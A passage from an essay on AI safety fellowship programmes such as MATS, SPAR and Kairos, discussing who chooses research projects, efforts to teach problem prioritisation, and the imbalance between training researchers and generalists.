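Mentors may also care more about speed than judgement. MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, a profile of an interpretability mentor, describes fast execution as highly important for applicants. A sense of which steps to take next is "also valuable", and wanting to use interpretability for AI safety "helps", but Conmy finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to work fast. This is sensible for a project that lasts only a few months, because the experienced person makes the hard choices, but it gives the newcomer less practice in making them.

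Employers that MATS interviewed in late 2025 described research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. It includes spotting promising directions and deciding what to work on without constant guidance. Yet technical employers were mostly looking for people who could quickly run experiments on an existing agenda. A majority expected that to change within two years, with AI doing more of the routine work and people who could start new lines of research becoming more valuable.

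It is harder to measure whether recruits choose problems because they are fashionable. Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, a catalogue of research, lists 44 papers on sparse coding, which tries to break a network's internal activity into separate concepts. It lists three on the more practical approach that the DeepMind team adopted. This might mean that most researchers are slow to switch, or just that the practical approach is too new to have many papers. The catalogue also covers the whole field, so it doesn't show which problems newcomers choose.

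### Who chooses the projects

The best-known figure on what fellows work on is now old. It comes from MATS's winter 2023–24 round, which had 63 fellows, and in which 52% of the final presentations featured interpretability. MATS itself thought this share was too high. It estimated that the field had only about 500 technical researchers, so a programme of around 60 people could accidentally shift the field's focus.

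But the fellows had limited control over that 52%. MATS picked its mentors first, then admitted fellows to match them. Mentors most often shaped their fellows' projects, and some assigned topics or offered a list. Ten of the 63 fellows had come through Nanda's training course on interpretability, so a good part of the total comes from the decision to give one popular mentor ten places.

MATS then changed the mix of research topics by changing its mentors. For winter 2025, it set up an independent advisory board to help select mentors, and deliberately reduced the share of interpretability in favour of testing models and overseeing or controlling them. It had room for about 40 mentors and 80 fellows, but 87 prospective mentors had asked for 223 fellows in total. MATS could therefore shift the balance of topics without any change in what applicants believed.

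The organisers' method for choosing mentors looks much like EA's for choosing causes. In 2023–24 they considered how much one more person on a mentor's agenda would reduce catastrophic risk, what the mentor would do without MATS, and whether the agenda might open up a new direction. They also wanted a range of agendas in case some failed. Because the organisers had made these comparisons, a fellow could end up working on a good problem without ever having compared problems themselves.

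This relies heavily on a few people's judgement of which agendas matter. If they are wrong, fellows who have never practised prioritisation are less likely to notice. Some of those fellows will become mentors, and a few will eventually choose mentors.

A more recent analysis has the same limitation as the 52%. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, published in December 2026, collects projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labels each by theme. Garg describes the projects as bets on where to train the next researchers. Mentors and programmes made most of these bets, because the lists show what was on offer before anyone had accepted a place.

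At SPAR, for example, mentors propose the projects. Senior researchers can propose anything within SPAR's focus areas, but junior graduate students and MATS fellows who want to mentor must stay close to what they already study. This rule probably improves supervision, but it also tends to keep new projects on topics that are already popular.

Applicants have some influence, because they choose which mentors to apply to. Mentors' acceptance rates in the 2023–24 round ranged from 33% down to 2.6% (almost 40 applicants per place). An applicant who wanted to work on neglected problems might have avoided the most oversubscribed mentor, although a mentor's reputation for good research is also a reason to apply.

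Fellows have more freedom in some programmes. GovAI's *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2026) says each fellow did a governance project "of their choice". MATS's *Summer 2026* describes research directions that fellows and mentors develop together. Even in these programmes, a newcomer will probably give a lot of weight to an experienced supervisor's suggestions.

### Teaching prioritisation without longtermism

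MATS has tried to teach fellows directly how to choose important problems. For the 2023–24 round, it replaced an outside alignment course with seven weekly discussions on AI strategy. These covered how advanced AI might arise, how hard alignment is, what AI companies were doing and what governments could do. One week was about how to prioritise AI safety research. MATS expected fellows to attend unless they opted out.

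The median fellow went to four of the seven discussions. Afterwards, 51% said they would have preferred fewer and another 5.7% many fewer, so MATS decided to make them optional.

Indifference to the big picture is one explanation, but fellows gave others. Each discussion took about half a day, including the reading, and that time got harder to spare as deadlines approached. Many wanted better facilitators. One found the material basic for anyone who already read LessWrong. Two others said they would have had some of these conversations anyway, so people who knew the arguments well had as much reason to stay away as people who didn't care about them.

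The low attendance and the clustering in interpretability are also poor evidence against recruiting outside EA, because MATS was much closer to EA at the time than it is now. Fellows in this round rated an EA Global conference higher than any other networking event.

EA's own courses have had trouble teaching people to compare causes, as Columbia's group showed. Even people who do compare causes can end up applying for the same positions as everyone else. Christopher Clay, who studied where fellows came from, describes doing this after a selective EA-linked fellowship for school-leavers. He spent six months thinking about which causes mattered most, reading a lot of 80,000 Hours, and applying to one fellowship after another without success.

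MATS's written assignment was probably more useful than its discussions. Halfway through the 2023–24 round, every fellow had to submit a research plan that described a danger from AI, explained how their work could reduce it (a "theory of change"), and set out a project. Ten former fellows marked the plans, and the median score was 76 out of 100. Fellows had good reason to take the plans seriously, because MATS used the scores to help decide who could stay for the extension, and many fellows reused parts of their plans in grant applications.

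None of this requires a view about future generations. A fellow who worries only about people alive today can explain how a deceptive AI system might cause a disaster and why a better test would help.

The timing was a weakness, though, because most fellows already had a project and a mentor by the middle of the programme, and a clever person can find a threat to justify almost any project. Fellows had to argue in the plan that their work could help, which is easier than showing that it would help more than something else. It might have been better to ask them, before they started, to compare the project with two alternatives and name a result that would make them drop it. MATS now asks some applicants to its Residency a question like the one about dropping the project.

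On average, MATS fellows raised their ratings of their own research taste by 1.35 points out of 10 and of their ability to construct a theory of change by 1.25, less than for technical depth (1.53) or breadth of knowledge (1.93). Self-ratings are weak evidence, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of any improvement came from MATS.

### Researchers and generalists

A researcher who compares problems honestly may conclude that the field needs them more in a role other than research. Clay (2025), in *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, counted more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships for researchers and only three for people who didn't want to be researchers. None of those three accepted more than 2% of applicants. Clay also cites a survey in which 25 EA leaders said the most valuable skills to recruit for were leadership, policy expertise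 and media engagement.

Clay thinks the imbalance reinforces itself. Fellowships select people for research talent, and former fellows find it easier to show employers that they care about the mission. They then get jobs running organisations or working on policy, for which research may not have prepared them well. Someone who would have been outstanding in government but narrowly misses out on a research fellowship may conclude that there is no place for them in AI safety.

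Kairos made a similar case in 2026 on a larger scale. It expected about 20 research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, while about seven programmes for other roles trained about 300. It said the hardest people to find were generalists, such as programme managers, recruiters, grantmakers, chiefs of staff and founders. A research vacancy often attracted dozens of qualified applicants, whereas a generalist vacancy might attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people who met the core requirements.

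These figures come from Kairos's experience and from conversations with about 30 senior people, and Kairos used them to announce its own programme. It claimed that generalists are harder to find than researchers, not that they do more good. Part of the shortage comes from how Kairos defined a generalist, since the core requirements included strong commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of AI safety. Kairos accepts that organisations can hire experienced outsiders for finance, law and human resources, but thinks generalists need that commitment and knowledge to spot good opportunities.

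Kairos counts a few thousand people doing AI safety research and a few hundred doing the other jobs. The fellowships were therefore training newcomers in roughly the same proportions as the field already employed people. One would expect this if nobody had asked whether those proportions were right, but it doesn't prove they were wrong.

A hiring manager who replied to Clay gave a reason to keep training researchers. Clay had imagined two applicants for a senior management job, a former MATS fellow who had become a research manager and a business graduate who managed people at a technology company. The hiring manager would choose the former fellow, who could learn to manage people, because they thought the other applicant couldn't learn enough of the technical side to set good priorities. A former civil servant agreed, and remembered teaching mathematics to non-technical people at an EA organisation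 until every one of them dropped out. If they are right, some research experience helps prepare someone to decide what a team should work on, but it is less clear why a recruiter or an events manager would need it.

There is also a practical reason for having few programmes for generalists. A weak research project mostly wastes a mentor's time, but a beginner who mishandles operations can do an organisation real damage. Clay had heard that employers were reluctant to take inexperienced operations staff for this reason.

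The programmes have begun to adjust. Kairos and Constellation, a Berkeley research centre, planned to take 15 to 30 generalists for a three-month residency in summer 2026, to run projects they designed themselves. Two of the newer programmes on Larkin's map, M3 and the Washington policy course, came out of that residency. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders that autumn. More people will probably train as generalists now that programmes offer them places and stipends. If they do, that would suggest that many earlier recruits became researchers because programmes offered research places, whatever the recruits believed the field needed.

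### What a fair comparison would need

Testing whether EA recruits choose better problems requires knowing what people want to work on before a mentor influences them. Applications are a good place to start. MATS asked its summer 2026 applicants which kinds of research interested them. If it also knew how each applicant first came across AI safety, it could compare the preferences of those who came through EA with everyone else's. It would need to compare people with similar skills, since a mathematician and a former diplomat ought to choose differently.

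Someone would then have to judge which choices were good. Several experts could rate the proposed work without knowing whose it was, but they would disagree, and a panel drawn from EA might reward applicants who shared its views. A panel with a range of opinions would at least show whether the result depended on who did the rating.

Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* suggests using a dataset of more than 600 alumni to study how many stay in the field and how their academic backgrounds relate to their later paths. Both would be worth knowing, but someone can stay in the field for years while working on an unimportant problem.

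A researcher could use the DeepMind team's change of direction to study switching by listing everyone who had done an interpretability fellowship by the end of 2024, then checking what they were working on two years later and how they had entered the field. Those who moved after the team announced its change in December 2025 might only have been following a famous group. People who had already moved by then, or who stayed and could explain why, would be more informative.
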